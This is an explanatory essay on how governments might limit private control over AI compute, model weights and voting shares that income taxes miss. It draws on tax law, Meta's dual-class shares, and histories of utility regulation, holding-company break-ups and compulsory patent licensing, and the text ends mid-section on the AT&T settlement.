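# Limiting control over AI that income taxes do not reach: computing power, model weights and shareholder votes

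## How control over AI can grow without taxable income

People and companies control advanced AI through computing power, the weights of the strongest models, and votes in the companies that own both, all of which they can hold for years without selling. Income taxes apply to profits and gains from sales, so they can miss these holdings even as the holder's power grows. Governments can also set direct limits, which are rules on what someone may own, decide or refuse to share, regardless of the income it yields. Courts and legislatures set such limits for grain warehouses, electricity companies, patents, radio spectrum and privatized state firms long before anyone proposed them for AI.

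A decision at Meta, the owner of Facebook, illustrates the gap. On October 20, 2026, holding companies of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, signed a written consent that creates a new class of Meta shares with no vote. Meta could do this without a shareholder meeting because the signers' 315.8 million Class B shares carried 56.1% of the votes, according to its *Schedule 14C* (2026). From January 19, 2027, every shareholder is to receive one of the new Class C shares for each share already held, and Meta can then sell more Class C shares to pay for AI. Management had forecast a need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Zuckerberg, who controls about 60.6% of the vote in all, told a board committee that he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power, according to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026).

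Almost none of this produces taxable income. US law generally does not treat a dividend as income when a company pays it in its own shares to all shareholders alike. Zuckerberg also earns little in wages, because Meta's board thinks his shareholding gives him enough incentive without cash pay or stock awards. He owes tax on cash dividends and on shares he sells, but he does not need to receive dividends or sell shares to keep control of Meta.

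In this case, the signers' voting rights, their share of the votes, exceed their cash-flow rights, their share of the profits. Meta had about 2.53 billion shares outstanding in January 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* (2025), so the block that signed the consent is roughly an eighth of the company. It carries more than half the votes because each Class B share has ten votes. Those votes determine who runs the company, and the people who run it decide what happens to its compute and model weights. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, mostly specialized chips in data centers. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who has them and enough chips can run it.

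### How profit becomes compute

Companies pay income tax on profit, so the tax they owe each year depends on when they may deduct the cost of what they buy. Ordinarily a company deducts the cost of equipment over several years, as depreciation, and computers are on a five-year schedule. Under expensing, it deducts the whole cost in the first year. Congress made full expensing permanent in July 2025 for equipment that companies acquire and put to use after January 19 of that year, as explained in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren from the Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), the congressional office that estimates the effects of tax bills.

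Suppose a company earns $100 billion before depreciation and spends $100 billion on chips in the same year. With expensing, its taxable income is zero. If it had to deduct the chips in five equal parts, it would deduct $20 billion, report $80 billion of taxable income and owe $16.8 billion at the federal rate of 21%. (The real default schedule is faster than equal parts, but its first-year deduction also comes to $20 billion.) Now let the company go on earning $100 billion a year and buy no more chips:

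| Billions of dollars | Deduction with expensing | Tax with expensing | Deduction in equal parts | Tax with equal parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 16.8 |
| Each of years 2 to 5 | 0 | 21 | 20 | 16.8 |
| Five-year total | 100 | 84 | 100 | 84 |

The company pays $84 billion in tax whether or not it expenses the chips. Expensing lets it defer $16.8 billion of that from the first year and pay it at $4.2 billion a year over the next four, which makes the tax break an interest-free loan from the Treasury. At an interest rate of 5%, the loan is worth about $1.9 billion, less than 2% of the price of the chips.

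The postponed tax comes due only when the company slows its buying. If it buys another $100 billion of chips every year, expensing keeps its taxable income at zero indefinitely. On the slower schedule, the deductions from successive purchases add up to $40 billion in the second year and $60 billion in the third, and by the fifth year they also cancel the whole profit. By then expensing has postponed $42 billion in tax, and that sum stays postponed as long as the company keeps buying at the same pace. If its purchases grow, so does the postponed tax. Purchases have been growing. Meta (2025), for example, expected to spend $66 billion to $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, about $30 billion more than the year before.

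The Joint Committee estimates that the 2025 change will cost $65.2 billion in 2027 but only $15.9 billion in 2034, because companies that have already deducted their equipment have less left to deduct later. This is the pattern of a deferral, in which the Treasury collects much of the money later. But the company has the chips from the first day and can train models on them before it pays the deferred tax.

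Weights can escape income tax in a simpler way. A company that spends $10 billion on researchers and computing to train a model worth $50 billion has costs to deduct and no sale to report. The 2025 law also lets companies deduct domestic research spending immediately again. Taxable income arises when customers pay for the model, but a company may reserve its best model for its own staff for a long time before then.

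### What the largest companies paid in 2025

Gardner (2026), in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*, calculated that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together paid 4.9% of their $315 billion in US profits in federal income tax for 2025. Tesla paid nothing. At the full 21% rate, the four companies would have owed about $51 billion more. Gardner works at the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a liberal research group that campaigns against such tax breaks, but he based his calculation on the companies' own annual reports.

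Low tax rates were common well outside technology that year. In ITEP's *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts, Corporate America Paid Less* (2026), the average rate for 706 large profitable companies was 10.4%, and 114 of them owed no current federal income tax. The hyperscalers, the largest data-center owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), stand out for the size of their tax savings. According to ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026), Microsoft paid $18.7 billion less than the full rate would have required, Alphabet $18.4 billion, Amazon $17.4 billion and Meta $13.7 billion.

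Deferral accounts for less than half of Meta's tax savings. The company owed $2.8 billion in current federal tax on $79.6 billion of US profit, or about 3.5%. Gardner (2026), in *Meta’s Federal Tax Rate Hits an All-Time Low*, attributed $5.0 billion of the savings to fast depreciation, $4.3 billion to deductions for employees' stock and $3.9 billion to research credits. Only the savings from depreciation are offset by higher tax later. Meta records this future tax as a deferred tax liability, which rose from $11.0 billion to $15.9 billion in one year, according to *Income Taxes*, the tax note to its 2025 annual report.

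The research credit may also be subsidizing compute. Seven senators have asked Meta about its reported practice of claiming the credit for AI data centers as experimental "pilot models" (Gioino, 2026, *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta's tax rate to 2%*). Meta answers that the facilities require real experimentation. A credit cuts tax outright, so any chips that qualify would bring a permanent saving on top of the deferral. Companies that borrow to build can also deduct the interest, a subsidy that Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* (2026) examines.

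Meta's accounting tax rates are not comparable with the 3.5%, because they add future taxes and one-time charges to the current bill. The accounting rate was 29.6% for 2025. It was 2% for the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of a single benefit of $8.03 billion. Gioino calculated that the rate would have been about 17% without that benefit.

Federal corporate tax payments also fell in 2026, by 25%, or $96 billion, according to budget forecasts cited that September in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026). Microsoft's current tax bill dropped from $14.1 billion to $2.5 billion in a year while its income rose sharply. Faler cautioned that nobody can separate out AI's share of the decline until the annual returns come in, because many companies had just finished paying off a one-time tax from 2017 and tariff refunds also affected the totals.

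### The minimum tax on book profits

Congress had already tried to stop profitable companies from paying very little tax. Since 2023 the corporate alternative minimum tax has required very large companies to pay at least 15% of the profits they report to shareholders, after certain adjustments. According to Gardner in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Meta Tax Giveaway $16 Billion Less Thanks to Biden-Era Law* (2025), the purpose was to cap the combined effect of separate tax breaks while leaving each one in place.

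One of the adjustments matters a great deal for AI. The Joint Committee pointed out that companies may deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year under both the minimum tax and the ordinary one. If the company with $100 billion of chips spread their cost over five years in its accounts, it would report a book profit of about $80 billion, and a 15% tax on that would be $12 billion. But the company can deduct the whole $100 billion under the minimum tax, so it owes nothing under either tax.

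The minimum tax has never held back chip purchases, but it does raise some companies' bills by limiting other tax breaks, especially research deductions. Meta recorded a charge of $15.93 billion in 2025, mostly because it no longer expected to use all the credits and deductions it had accumulated. Even so, Meta (2025) told investors to expect a "significant reduction" in its federal cash tax payments. In February 2026 the Treasury issued Notice 2026-7, which eased the treatment of older research costs, and Meta booked the $8.03 billion benefit as a result.

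### Why an owner can wait

Individual shareholders can also defer tax. Under the realization rule, a gain in an asset's value counts as income only when the owner sells or exchanges the asset. A founder whose shares rise from almost nothing to $100 billion owes no income tax on the gain while still holding them.

Such a founder can still spend by borrowing against the shares. Selling $1 billion of shares would cost up to $238 million in federal tax, at the top rate of 23.8%, and any votes attached to the shares would go to the buyer. Borrowing $1 billion at 5% costs $50 million a year in interest. The loan is not income, because the founder must repay it, and the founder keeps the votes. When the founder dies, a rule called the step-up in basis lets the heirs treat the shares' value on that day as their purchase price. No one then owes income tax on the shares' gain during the founder's lifetime,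 though an estate tax may still apply.

Owners hold on to their shares to keep control as well as to save tax. *What, Exactly are we Trying to Tax?*, an article in the finance newsletter The Diff, likens a great fortune to a second currency, good for buying control of companies but of little use for everyday purchases. On this view, a tax on realized gains makes some sense because it falls when an owner turns power into consumption. For anyone worried about the power itself, that timing is a defect, because owners pay only when they give up control.

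Non-voting shares weaken even that connection. Once Zuckerberg holds a non-voting Class C share for each voting share, he can sell the Class C shares, pay tax on the gain and keep every vote, though an agreement with Meta restricts such sales. If he sold all the Class C shares from the block that signed the consent, the block's stake in the company would fall from about an eighth to about a sixteenth, but its voting power would not change.

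Congress's power to tax gains before a sale depends largely on whether those gains already count as income. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. That is nearly unworkable for a tax on fortunes, because a state with few billionaires would need enormous rates to raise its share. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts taxes on "incomes" from this rule.

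In *Moore v. United States*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court left open whether the Sixteenth Amendment covers only gains that a taxpayer has received. The Moores owned part of a foreign company and challenged a one-time tax on its accumulated profits, which it had not paid out to them. They argued that the amendment has this limit, and the government denied it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires “Realization”* (2024) recounts. The Moores lost seven to two, on grounds that BDO's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Section 965 Transition Tax* rightly calls narrow. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the company itself had realized the income and that Congress may tax shareholders on their company's income.

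That reasoning does not help a government that wants to tax the rising price of a founder's shares, because that gain is not the company's income. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) listed the issues the Court expressly did not decide, including taxes on "holdings, wealth, or net worth" and taxes on appreciation. Amy Coney Barrett and Samuel Alito voted against the Moores but agreed with the dissenters, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, that income must be realized before Congress can tax it. Fortune (2024) noted that these four justices are one short of a majority. The Court has therefore not forbidden a federal tax on unrealized gains, but it could still strike one down.

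### Taxes already in the share price

Some economists reject the premise that these fortunes are untaxed. Investors value a share by what they expect the company to earn after tax, so the taxes they foresee already lower its price. *The Government Has a Bigger Slice of Google Than Its Founders Do* (McLean, 2026) applies this reasoning to Alphabet, Google's parent. The company's market value of $4.56 trillion was about 35 times its after-tax profit. Applying the same multiple to the $26.7 billion it recorded in taxes gives governments a claim worth about $935 billion. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, held shares worth $547 billion.

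The estimate uses a generous tax figure. According to Alphabet's tax note, *Income Taxes*, only $18.4 billion of the $26.7 billion was current tax; the rest was tax for later years. Using the smaller number reduces the governments' claim to about $644 billion, which is still more than the founders' stake. This still supports McLean's point that comparing a billionaire's wealth with the taxes paid so far leaves out a large stream of future taxes. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) similarly argued for patience, because the market value of AI companies does not yet reflect taxable profits and investors who sell could owe tax on their gains.

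This is a good answer to a complaint about revenue, at least if the postponed taxes do arrive, but it doesn't address control. The Treasury's $935 billion claim gives it no vote on Alphabet's board and no say over who may use its models, and a larger claim wouldn't change that. If Congress doubled the corporate tax, every Alphabet share would lose value in the same proportion, and each shareholder would have the same fraction of the votes as before. The company would have less cash for chips, but the same people would decide how to use them.

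### Taxing income, taxing holdings and limiting control

Proposals to deal with all this fall into three groups, and people often argue for one of them with reasons that support another.

The most familiar option is to tax income better. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner want to curb the investment breaks for data centers, and others would end the step-up at death or treat large loans against shares as sales. These changes would bring in money sooner, including some that would otherwise never be collected. They would probably have little effect on who holds compute. The company with $100 billion of chips would have to pay another $16.8 billion in the first year, but it would still own the chips. Gardner himself told Faler that the idea that companies build data centers because of the tax laws "doesn't pass the laugh test". If he is right, ending the breaks would raise revenue because companies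 would keep building without them.

Some taxes do not depend on income. A wealth tax takes a percentage of what someone owns, a compute tax applies to chips or their use, and a token tax applies to the fragments of text that a model processes. Bunn and Muresiano object that compute and token taxes penalize the adoption of a new technology. Taxing wealth is also politically difficult. In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, including their stakes in companies, as Kaplow (2026) reported in *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*. They also passed a measure that makes such a tax much harder to enact in future, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

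A tax on holdings can reduce an owner's control, depending on what the owner sells to pay it. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a yearly 5% wealth tax on billionaires. An owner who paid it by selling voting shares each year would have about 60% of the original holding after ten years. An owner with non-voting shares or enough cash could pay without losing any votes. Gioino noted that Meta's Class C shares would let Zuckerberg raise enough for a California wealth tax without giving up control. A compute tax has a similar weakness, since the richest companies can best afford it, and it might drive out their smaller rivals first.

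A direct limit restricts the holding itself. It might cap the chips one company may own, require a company to let competitors use its model on fair terms, or forbid shares with extra votes. The limit applies whatever the company's profits, and the company cannot pay to escape it. Some taxes can have similar effects. A tax high enough to make a holding pointless works much like a ban, and a tax that companies pay in voting shares transfers control as well as money. But a limit usually raises little or no revenue, and someone has to measure the chips or votes and enforce the rule against a company with a strong incentive to avoid it. A limit is also less flexible than a tax. A company that pays a compute tax can still build its next data center if the project is worth the added expense, while a company at its cap cannot add chips, however useful they would be.

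## 1877–1935: Public utilities and the break-up of holding companies

American law on direct limits grew out of a dispute over grain storage in Chicago. In the 1870s, seven or eight western states sent their grain east through the city, where steam-powered elevators lifted it from railway cars into bins and later loaded it onto ships. By 1874, about thirty people owned the city's fourteen elevators, but nine firms controlled them. Every January, these firms published the storage prices they had agreed on for the year.

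Illinois passed a law in 1871 to regulate grain warehouses in its largest cities. Owners had to get a license, post a $10,000 bond, publish their prices once a year and charge all customers alike. They could charge no more than two cents a bushel for the first thirty days and half a cent for each further fifteen days. Munn & Scott, the firm that ran the Northwestern Elevator, operated without a license and charged more than the law allowed. A court in Chicago fined the firm $100. Munn & Scott appealed to the US Supreme Court, arguing that Illinois had deprived them of property without due process of law.

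The Court upheld the Illinois law in *Munn v. Illinois* on March 1, 1877, by seven votes to two, according to a case summary from Oxford University Press. Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who had written that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. In Hale's example, a wharf owner may normally charge whatever customers will pay, but the owner of the only wharf in a port may charge no more than a reasonable price. Waite's opinion, which Justia reproduces, applied the same reasoning to the elevators because they stood in the "gateway of commerce" and together might amount to a "virtual" monopoly.

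Waite's reasoning applied well beyond government-granted monopolies, since he looked only at how the business worked. He also thought it irrelevant that Munn & Scott had built their elevator nine years before the law. He wrote that an owner who disliked regulation could leave the business, and that anyone who thought a legislature had set an unfair price should "resort to the polls, not to the courts." Justice Stephen Field dissented, calling the principle "subversive of the rights of private property." He feared it would leave almost any business at the mercy of a legislature.

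The Court reaffirmed *Munn* in *Budd v. New York* in 1892, then spent much of the 1920s narrowing the class of businesses whose prices a state could control. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), a case about milk prices, it gave up the idea that states could control prices only in a closed class of businesses. Legislatures had meanwhile applied the public-utility idea to stockyards, ice plants, hotels and insurance, according to the historian William Novak. The tax scholar Avi-Yonah quotes Novak in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* and suggests a similar approach to AI.

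### What a utility owes its customers

Hale wrote that a ferry owner must "give attendance at due times," keep the boat in order and take only a reasonable toll. American regulators built on these duties. A utility had to serve everyone in its area who would pay the approved price and offer similar customers the same terms. A public body supervised the price. In return, an electricity company usually received the exclusive right to serve its territory.

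Equal terms mattered as much as low prices, because a railroad that gave one oil refiner a secret discount could ruin the refiner's rivals without overcharging anyone. Illinois's 1870 constitution had imposed a related duty on railroads, which had to deliver grain to any elevator their tracks could reach and let elevators connect to those tracks. In 1887 Congress extended regulation to interstate railroads by requiring published rates, banning unjust discrimination and creating the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enforce the law. From 1907 many states set up commissions with similar powers over electricity companies.

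These duties take away part of an owner's power but not the ownership itself. The owner of a grain elevator could no longer turn away a rival's grain or charge a friend less for storage, but still decided whether to build another elevator and who would run it. The duties are easiest to enforce when the product is uniform, because a regulator can readily check whether two farmers paid the same price to store a bushel of wheat.

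### How regulators set prices

In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the Supreme Court held that a railroad has a constitutional right to a fair return on its property. This limited the freedom that Waite had given legislatures, and it obliged regulators to work out what a fair return was. The formula they came to use is:

**allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (rate of return × capital invested)**

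An electricity company might have $10 billion invested in power plants and lines. Each year it spends $3 billion on fuel, wages and other operating costs, and its equipment loses $0.5 billion in value. If the commission allows a 10% return on that investment, the company may collect $3 billion + $0.5 billion + $1 billion, or $4.5 billion a year. If it expects to sell 50 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the average price is 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

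The formula gives the company little reason to save money. If it cuts its fuel bill by $100 million, the commission will reduce its allowed revenue by $100 million at the next review, and shareholders keep the saving only until then.

Limiting a utility's return can also reward waste. The allowed return should match the cost of capital, which is what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk, but commissions can only estimate that figure. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson worked out that when the allowed return is too high, a company gains by building more than it needs. If the allowed return is 10% and the cost of capital is 8%, each extra $1 billion invested brings in $100 million a year and costs $80 million to finance, so the company gains $20 million a year.

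Suppose that $1 billion of new equipment would save $60 million a year in operating costs, ignoring depreciation. The investment is wasteful, because the capital costs $80 million a year. But customers pay $100 million a year for that capital, so the company's shareholders gain $20 million. Customers save only the $60 million in operating costs, so they lose $40 million.

Averch and Johnson proved the general result by assuming that a company maximizes profit under a ceiling on its return. Let *r* be the cost of capital, *s* the allowed return and *w* the wage. A company that minimizes its costs adds capital until the ratio between what one more unit of capital and one more unit of labor can produce equals *r/w*. Under the ceiling, the company goes on until the ratio falls to

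**[r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)] / w**

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how much the ceiling restricts profit. Whenever *s* is greater than *r*, the expression is smaller than *r/w*, and the company behaves as if capital were cheaper than it is. The incentive reverses if the commission sets *s* below *r*, because the company then loses money on every new investment.

Economists who tested this prediction on American power plants in the 1970s reached conflicting results. Commissions can also refuse to count a plant that customers do not need. Still, a generous return on data centers would encourage their owners to build more, which would make it harder to limit how much compute a company holds.

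### Regulators and the companies they supervise

Every number in the pricing formula can be disputed, and the company has the most to gain from winning. This raises a general objection to regulation, that an agency may come to serve the industry it supervises (regulatory capture). George Stigler gave the standard economic explanation in 1971. If a price increase brings one company $100 million at the expense of ten million customers, each customer loses $10. The company will send lawyers and engineers to every hearing, but hardly any customer will give up a day to save $10.

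The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) became the standard example of a regulator captured by the industry it oversees. According to *The Great Pyramids of America* (Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues, 2013), the commission came to see its task as keeping freight rates up. The railroads lobbied to protect its authority from other agencies, and the commission later sought to regulate trucks and ships to control their competition with the railroads. Congress freed the railroads to set their own rates in 1980 and abolished the ICC in 1995.

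An agency can also fail because it has fewer resources than the companies it regulates. State electricity commissions in the 1920s lacked the money and experienced staff to take on large companies in court, according to *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (Kent, 1993), a history from the federal Energy Information Administration. Both problems are worst where an agency must keep making complicated decisions about money, while a rule that everyone pays the published price leaves less to dispute.

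### Control through a chain of companies

State commissions supervised the companies that supplied electricity, but by the 1920s those companies were usually controlled from outside, through holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. Kent reports that by 1930, nineteen holding companies controlled 90% of the country's operating electricity companies. Many of them formed pyramids, in which one holding company controlled another, and so on down to the companies that owned the power plants.

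Suppose a founder owns just over half of company A, which owns just over half of B, which owns just over half of C, which owns just over half of D. The founder chooses A's directors, who decide how A votes its shares in B, and so on down the chain. At each step the founder keeps control but loses about half of the cash-flow rights:

| Company | Founder's position | Founder's cash-flow rights |
|---|---|---|
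| A | Controls the majority vote | about 50% |
| B | Controls the majority vote | about 25% |
| C | Controls the majority vote | about 12.5% |
| D | Controls the majority vote | about 6.25% |

If D's shares are worth $16 billion and the companies above it own nothing else, the founder controls D with a stake worth about $1 billion. Dual-class shares can similarly let someone control a single company while owning a small part of its equity.

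The gap gives the founder a reason to take money out of D in other ways. Say the founder also owns all of a private engineering firm, and D overpays that firm by $160 million. The founder loses about $10 million as a shareholder in D but gains the full $160 million as the firm's owner. The other shareholders in the chain bear the rest of the cost, unless D is a utility and its commission accepts the bill as an operating cost, in which case D's customers pay.

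This was a serious weakness in price regulation because the pricing formula depends on a utility's costs being real, and a holding company could control both parties to a contract and decide what its own subsidiary paid. Kent describes excessive fees for engineering and construction, which the utilities then added to the capital on which they earned a return. Holding companies also borrowed from their utilities without offering security. State commissions could do little about this, because the Supreme Court had barred states from directly regulating power sales across state lines, and the commissions had no authority over the costs of that trade.

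Debt let investors control a pyramid of companies with less money. In Kent's example, three utilities have assets of $30 million and raise half of their money from bonds, a quarter from preferred shares with a fixed return and no vote, and a quarter from voting shares. A holding company can buy all the voting shares for $7.5 million. If each holding company raises money in the same proportions, a second can buy the first's voting shares for about $1.9 million, a third can buy the second's for about $470,000, and a fourth can buy the third's for $117,187. The investor who provides that $117,187 controls assets worth 256 times as much.

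If the utilities' assets rise in value by 5%, the top company receives the entire $1.5 million gain, almost thirteen times its investment. But a fall of 0.4% wipes the investment out. Samuel Insull's Middle West Utilities, which served some 5,300 communities, collapsed in this way. Its share price reached $570 in 1929, and it went into receivership in April 1932, after falling profits left it unable to meet its fixed payments.

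Kandel and colleagues found that controlling owners in the real pyramids typically held about 70% of the common shares at each step, more than the bare majorities in the A-to-D example. Four steps of 70% leave the founder with 24% of the cash-flow rights in D instead of 6%. But they counted only the main class of common shares, and note that other classes could have widened the gap between control and cash-flow rights. Common shareholders had also supplied only a fraction of the capital they controlled, because the rest came from bonds and preferred shares.

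Pyramids also existed outside electricity. The same study identified 26 business groups that each controlled at least three publicly traded companies in 1932, and only eight of these groups were mainly in utilities. During the 1930s, such groups held about a third of all US corporate assets. The largest, the Morgan group, had revenues equal to about 6.5% of the country's gross domestic product.

### The two measures of 1935

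After a seven-year investigation, the Federal Trade Commission told Congress that it could either regulate utility holding companies or suppress them. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to eliminate them. Kent records that Roosevelt considered the concentration of wealth and power in electricity "private socialism." In 1935 Congress adopted a tax that made all corporate pyramids more expensive and a law that prohibited most existing ones in electricity and gas.

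The tax applied to dividends that one company paid to another, which had been exempt since 1918. The rate was barely 2% at first and reached about 14% by the early 1940s, but the tax applied again each time the money moved up a level. A dividend from D would be taxed three times, as it passed to C, B and A, before A could pay the founder. In total, the tax would take 5.9% of the money at a 2% rate and 36% at a 14% rate.

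From 1942 a company could avoid the tax by owning at least 85% of the company below it. If A, B and C all raised their stakes to 85%, the founder could still control D by owning half of A, but would need a stake worth about $4.9 billion instead of $1 billion, carrying about 31% of D's cash-flow rights. The tax made control more expensive but did not forbid it. As with other income taxes, though, an owner who wanted control more than cash could avoid it by leaving the profits in D.

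The Public Utility Holding Company Act, which Roosevelt signed on August 26, 1935, set direct limits on holding companies. It treated any company with 10% or more of a utility's voting shares as a holding company, and let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) add anyone else who had a "controlling influence." Holding companies had to register with the SEC and get permission to issue shares or buy other utilities. They could sell services to their utilities only at cost, could no longer borrow from them, and could not give money to political campaigns.

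Section 11 of the Act, which the industry called the "death sentence," dealt with the groups' structure:

- A holding company could keep a single integrated system, whose parts were physically connected or could be, within one area or region.
- The system must not be so large that it weakened local management, efficient operation or effective regulation.
- No more than two layers of holding companies could stand above an operating utility.
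- A group could own other businesses only if they were incidental or economically necessary to the utility.

In the A-to-D example, the limit on layers would stop the founder from controlling D but still let them control C with only 12.5% of its cash-flow rights. Limiting each group to one connected system did more to reduce the size of the empires, because a group with utilities scattered over twenty states had to give up most of them however it arranged its shares.

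### Seventeen years to break up the groups

The industry fought the law from the start. The House of Representatives dropped the death sentence from its bill, and Congress restored it only after a scandal over the companies' lobbying, which they had paid for with money they could recover from customers. The companies then brought 58 court cases. Pérez-González (2015), in *Organizational Form and Firm Performance*, sets out what followed:

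| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1935 | Congress passes the Act |
| 1938 | The Supreme Court upholds the duty to register, and the companies register |
| 1940 | The SEC begins formal proceedings, after the companies propose to keep their scattered holdings |
| 1946 | The Supreme Court upholds the death sentence |
| 1952 | Nearly all companies comply |

Typically, the top holding company disappeared, its largest connected system survived as one company, and its shareholders received shares in the other utilities or the proceeds from selling them. By the end of 1950 the holding companies had given up 759 companies with assets of more than $10 billion, according to a count by the SEC's chairman that Kandel and colleagues cite. Ten utility groups operated in ten or more states in 1938, and none did by 1950. The sector's remaining pyramids averaged two levels in 1950, down from four in 1940.

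The number of business groups in all industries fell from 28 to 18 over the same decade. Twelve disappeared, and two new ones split off from existing groups. The share of corporate assets in such groups fell from more than 40% to about 10%.

### Which measure did the work

For a time economists credited the break-up mainly to the dividend tax. Randall Morck argued in 2005 that the tax had quickly broken up American business groups. Bank and Cheffins (2010), in *The Corporate Pyramid Fable*, tested that claim with SEC filings from 1936 to 1938 by companies that held at least 10% of another company's shares. Few of these companies sold their entire stakes after the tax took effect, and many bought more shares. Bank and Cheffins concluded that the tax was too small to matter much and that the 1935 Act had ended the pyramids in utilities. They argued that pyramids had never been common in other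 industries.

Morck then co-wrote *The Great Pyramids of America*, which followed ownership from 1926 to 1950 and revised both accounts. It found many pyramids outside utilities, whose break-up the 1935 Act cannot explain. It also found that most groups broke up in the 1940s, after Bank and Cheffins's data end, when the tax was several times higher. As the rate rose, pyramids became flatter, and the average stake groups held in their companies grew from 66% in 1940 to 75% in 1950.

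The evidence for the Act is more direct than the evidence for the tax. The SEC named the companies it ordered groups to restructure, and Kandel and colleagues matched 149 of them to the roughly 900 companies that left business groups between 1937 and 1950. Five of the twelve groups that disappeared in the 1940s had more than a third of their publicly traded companies on the SEC's list. No such list exists for the tax. Its timing fits the decline of the groups, but so does the timing of other reforms, including a 1940 law that heavily restricted holding companies unless they owned more than half of the companies they controlled.

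Antitrust law seems to have done little to break up the groups. Federal agencies brought 640 antitrust cases in the 1940s, but only fifteen involved companies in these groups. The paper concludes that the break-up took several measures, kept up for years in a favorable political climate. This is plausible, but one country's history cannot show which of the measures were necessary.

### What happened to the separated companies

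The holding companies had warned that the Act would ruin the industry. Pérez-González checked this with records from 291 electricity companies between 1937 and 1960. In 1935, 86% of operating electricity companies belonged to a holding company. By 1955 more than 40% of those companies had become independent.

Simply comparing utilities that left their groups with those that stayed would be misleading, because the best utilities might have been the most likely to leave. Pérez-González therefore used geography, since the death sentence fell hardest on groups with scattered utilities, whether or not those utilities were well run. A company was three times as likely to become independent if 75% of its group's companies were far from the parent as if 25% were. Using only the differences in independence that distance could predict, he found that independent companies were more productive, wasted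 less energy and grew faster. Their prices were generally no higher, and prices fell sharply at companies whose former owners had challenged the Act in court. This suggests that some of those owners had been defending their ability to overcharge.

Mahoney (2012), in *The Public Utility Pyramids*, studied share prices around the main events in Congress. When the Act looked more likely to pass, the top holding companies and their subsidiaries both lost value. If the holding companies had mainly been exploiting their subsidiaries' other shareholders, the subsidiaries' shares should have risen. Mahoney took the subsidiaries' fall as evidence that those shareholders benefited from having a controlling owner.

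Both findings can be true. If a group overcharged its customers and shared some of the profit with outside shareholders, a break-up would hurt the shareholders and help the customers. Share prices in 1935 also reflected investors' fears, whereas Pérez-González measured how the companies performed afterwards.

### Why Congress repealed the Act

The Act lasted seventy years, but Congress began to make exceptions once the industry changed. In 1978 Congress exempted the owners of certain renewable plants and of plants that produce both heat and power. The Act's limits still kept most utilities out of the growing independent power business, because they could not freely invest in independent plants outside their own systems. In 1992 Congress exempted companies that generate electricity only for the wholesale market. By then, the number of electricity holding companies exempt under the Act's older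 provisions had also risen from 45 to 97, according to *Electricity Supply* (1991), testimony from GAO, Congress's audit office.

Supporters of full repeal said that the ownership rules kept out new investors and discouraged spending on power lines, and that newer laws protected customers well enough. The SEC, which enforced the Act, also asked Congress more than once to repeal it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (2006). Opponents replied that the Act still stopped holding companies from dominating markets and from using a utility's safe income to support risky ventures. Congress repealed the Act through the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the repeal took effect on February 8, 2006.

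The replacement relies mainly on disclosure. Federal and state energy regulators can inspect the books of holding companies and their affiliates, and large mergers still need federal approval. But holding companies can again buy utilities in distant regions and own unrelated businesses. Van Orden points out in *Power Play* that repeal also ended the ban on using company money in political campaigns, so utilities can now help elect the politicians who oversee their prices.

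## 1945–2003: Forced patent licences and limits on radio spectrum

The 1935 Act limited who could own electricity companies. After the Second World War, American courts and regulators also limited control over patents and radio frequencies, usually without changing who owned the companies that held them. A 1956 settlement required AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, to license its patents to almost anyone who asked. From 1994 to 2003, a federal cap limited how much mobile-phone spectrum one company could hold in any area.

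### How compulsory licensing works

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention. In the 1950s, patents lasted 17 years from the date of issue. The owner normally decides who gets a license and at what price. Under compulsory licensing, the owner keeps the patent and can still use the invention, but must license it to every applicant.

A patent owner who must license rivals but may charge any royalty can still keep them out. For example, a manufacturer that makes a 4% profit on its sales would lose money if it paid a royalty of 5% of sales. In a 1950 antitrust case against United States Gypsum, the US Supreme Court ruled that the company should license all its patents on gypsum products to all applicants on equal terms. If the parties could not agree on a royalty, the trial court would provide for a reasonable one. In *United States v. General Electric Co.* (1953), a federal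 court in New Jersey dedicated General Electric's existing patents on lamps and lamp parts to the public, so anyone could use them without paying a royalty.

### The AT&T settlement

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how AT&T controlled every stage of the telephone industry. Its operating companies owned or controlled 85% of local telephone facilities and bought all their equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric. Western Electric made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment. AT&T's research subsidiary, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell.

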